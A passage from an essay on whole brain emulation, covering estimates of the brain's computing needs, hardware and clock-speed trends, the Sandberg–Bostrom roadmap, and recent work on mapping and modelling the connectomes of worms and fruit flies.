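The higher of the FAQ's two estimates, 10¹⁷ instructions a second, is the product of Bostrom's rough figures for neurons, synapses, signals and instructions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) had assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron and five bits per signal, which comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. He noted that tracking signals to the nearest thousandth of a second would multiply the figure by ten, but he made no large adjustment because he thought his other numbers were too high.

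Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, rather than on a count of synapses, because engineers could already do the retina's job with a program. According to *After Life*, the retina produces a million results ten times a second, reporting things like edges and movement, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each. That makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000, which gives 10¹³ instructions a second. His later estimate, given in the FAQ, was 10¹⁴.

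Moravec's figure is the computing power needed to do the brain's work with efficient programs, and the higher figure is the computing power needed to simulate every synapse. Bostrom pointed out that programmers could use the more efficient method only if they knew what each group of a thousand neurons does, and that they might not learn this until after somebody had built a human-level AI. Uploading is attractive because it doesn't require this knowledge. The first people to make an upload should therefore expect to need roughly the higher figure.

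More recent numbers are fairly close to the earlier estimate. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million operations a second. If human neurons need as many, simulating the 86 billion in a human brain would take between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Running the upload a thousand times faster would require a thousand times the computing power in any of these estimates. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that would take about another fifteen years.

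Forecasts of total computing power were largely accurate. In 1998 Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the first mark in 2005, and Summit passed the second in 2018. In late 2025 the fastest machine on the public rankings, El Capitan, performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is enough arithmetic to run a human brain at 18 times its normal speed by the FAQ's higher estimate, or 18,000 times by Moravec's.

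### One fast copy or a thousand slow ones

The FAQ also assumes that an upload on a computer a thousand times more powerful than a brain would think a thousand times faster. But engineers cannot always turn extra computing power into speed.

A program that imitates a brain works in rounds. In each round, it takes the signals from earlier rounds and works out which neurons fire next. Bostrom thought it would usually be enough for each round to cover a thousandth of a second of brain time, so an upload at normal speed needs 1,000 rounds a second. At a thousand times normal speed, the computer has a microsecond for each round, and at a million times it has a nanosecond. In a nanosecond, light travels 30 centimetres and a 5.5-gigahertz clock ticks five or six times. More processors can share the work within a round, but they have to exchange results before they can start the next one. (Signals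 between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds, so a designer would have a few rounds in which to deliver those.)

A thousand uploads at normal speed need as many instructions a second as one upload at a thousand times normal speed, but they never have to wait for one another, so their owner could run them on a thousand separate machines in different cities. Once one upload works, the owner could make the crowd of workers that Hanson imagined by copying files and buying more of the same hardware, whereas making one very fast upload requires a better machine.

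For decades this difference hardly mattered, because chips with more transistors also had faster clocks. Bostrom remarked in 1998 that the two had been "highly correlated" so far, and that future gains in computing power might come in other ways. The correlation ended about six years later. The fastest desktop processors had gone from 1 gigahertz in early 2000 to 3.8 in late 2004, but in October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4. Smaller transistors had previously needed less voltage, so engineers could raise the clock speed without making each square millimetre of chip much hotter. But voltages became so low that transistors leaked current, and engineers could not lower the voltage much further. A faster clock now meant a hotter chip, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. If clock speeds had kept growing at their 2000 to 2004 rate,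 they would have reached nearly 50 gigahertz by late 2013.

Since then, most of the growth in computing power has come from processors working in parallel. Bostrom had pointed out that many moderately fast processors would suit a brain, since its neurons also work in parallel. This is a good argument that a brain could be run at normal speed, but a much weaker one that it could be run faster. A thousandfold speedup may still be possible with special hardware, because a 5.5-gigahertz chip completes 5,500 clock cycles in a microsecond. But Moore's law no longer gives much reason to expect a millionfold speedup.

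Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing power does. Simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single top AI chip can supply. But the simulation needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has less than a third of a terabyte, so several chips have to share the model and keep exchanging signals. A fly has about a five-hundredth as many neurons as a mouse, and a simulation of its whole brain fits on one chip, so the first brain to be run faster than it runs in life will probably be an insect's.

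### Slicing up a brain and running the copy

Somebody has to copy a person's brain before they can run that person's mind at any speed. Sandberg and Bostrom based their roadmap partly on a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, attended by Hanson and Eugene Leitl, both veterans of the Extropians list. The roadmap calls uploading "whole brain emulation". An emulation reproduces the inner workings that make a system behave as it does, whereas a simulation may reproduce only the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate her style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if a friend asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

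The roadmap describes the same steps as the FAQ: scan a brain, build a model from the scan, and run it. To build the model, software has to trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses, and estimate from the images how each part behaves. The running model also needs either a simulated body and surroundings or a robot.

Sandberg and Bostrom, like Hanson, thought the builders could copy a brain without understanding how it works as a whole, as long as they knew its parts and the rules by which each part responds to the others. This works only if there is a level of detail below which finer details stop mattering, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, since a programmer can imitate an old computer by copying what it does with ones and zeros, without simulating the currents in its wires. But predicting a turbulent fluid requires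 simulating it down to the smallest scale, and if brains are like turbulent fluids, emulation is infeasible.

Most of the workshop's participants expected that an emulation would have to simulate at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps also the electrical and chemical activity inside different parts of each cell. They thought this would require a scanner that could resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be about 50 nanometres across.

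Sandberg and Bostrom did not know whether brains have scale separation, or at what level. They also did not know how much a picture of a neuron could reveal about its behaviour. Electron microscopes show shapes and connections clearly but reveal little about chemistry. The roadmap proposes scanning tissue whose function is already known and checking whether software can work out that function from the images.

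The roadmap then moves from a worm to an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. For the insect or snail, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training the animal before scanning it, to see whether the copy remembers what the animal learned.

### Which brains have people mapped?

Efforts to scan nervous systems have gone well. In 1986, biologists published the first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, or connectome, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) also lists complete maps for the larvae of a sea squirt and a marine worm, and for larval and adult fruit flies.

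*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, June 2026) described a female fly's brain and nerve cord as one connected system of about 160,000 neurons. The team cut the tissue into 7,010 slices and imaged it at 4 by 4 by 45 nanometres, slightly finer than the roadmap's requirement. Software traced the neurons, and 155 people then spent 38.6 person-years correcting its mistakes. Even so, the team has identified the cells on both sides of only 18 per cent of the synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) had already mapped a male fly, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

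Mapping a whole mammalian brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. A similar-sized human piece, less than a millionth of the brain, contains some 16,000 identified neurons, of which people have fully checked 104. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives.

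### Models that behave like animals

A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong those synapses are, how long their signals take or how easily each neuron fires. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 125,000 fly neurons as simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. They dealt with most of the missing information by giving all the units the same settings, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant, which they found by trial and error.

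When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also tested some of its predictions on living flies by activating neurons with light. The model also did well on the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae. The model left out nearly everything about a neuron except its connections, so its success is some evidence for scale separation, at least for simple behaviour in flies. Mineault cautions that wiring determines more of what happens in a fly's brain than in the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger part.

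In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model based on Shiu's to a simulated fly body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. It had published the code for the brain model, but not yet for the connection to the body, which was the new part. In September, after the release of the male fly's connectome, people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing video games. Mineault wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. He examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a working loop from the senses to movement. In some, the creators had trained flexible software on top of the connectome, which made the connectome "beside the point".

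Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic behaviour proves little. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs or nerves to control them. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes the obvious precaution of leaving out the training. The roadmap's memory test would be stronger evidence, because a network trained only to walk could not reproduce what one particular animal had learned. No one seems to have passed it yet.

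The remaining problem is hard even for the worm. Its connectome was mapped forty years ago, and models that include its body reproduce some of its behaviour. But researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once, and they still cannot reliably infer how a neuron behaves from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues see no prospect of recording every neuron in a living mammal in the foreseeable future, so uploading a human brain would depend on that inference. Kyllmann and Keesey add that a connectome does not show how synapses change over a lifetime. An upload that could not change its connections would be unable to form lasting memories, however fast it ran.

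In 1998 Bostrom thought that neuroscientists were "not very far from knowing" the brain's learning rules, and that they might know enough to simulate the cortex efficiently by 2004 to 2008. His hardware forecasts were good, but he was much too optimistic about neuroscience. Ten years later, he and Sandberg suggested that neuroscience might progress more slowly than computing because businesses and gamers pay for better computers whether or not anybody wants to copy a brain, while hardly anyone outside brain emulation needs to slice and trace whole brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.
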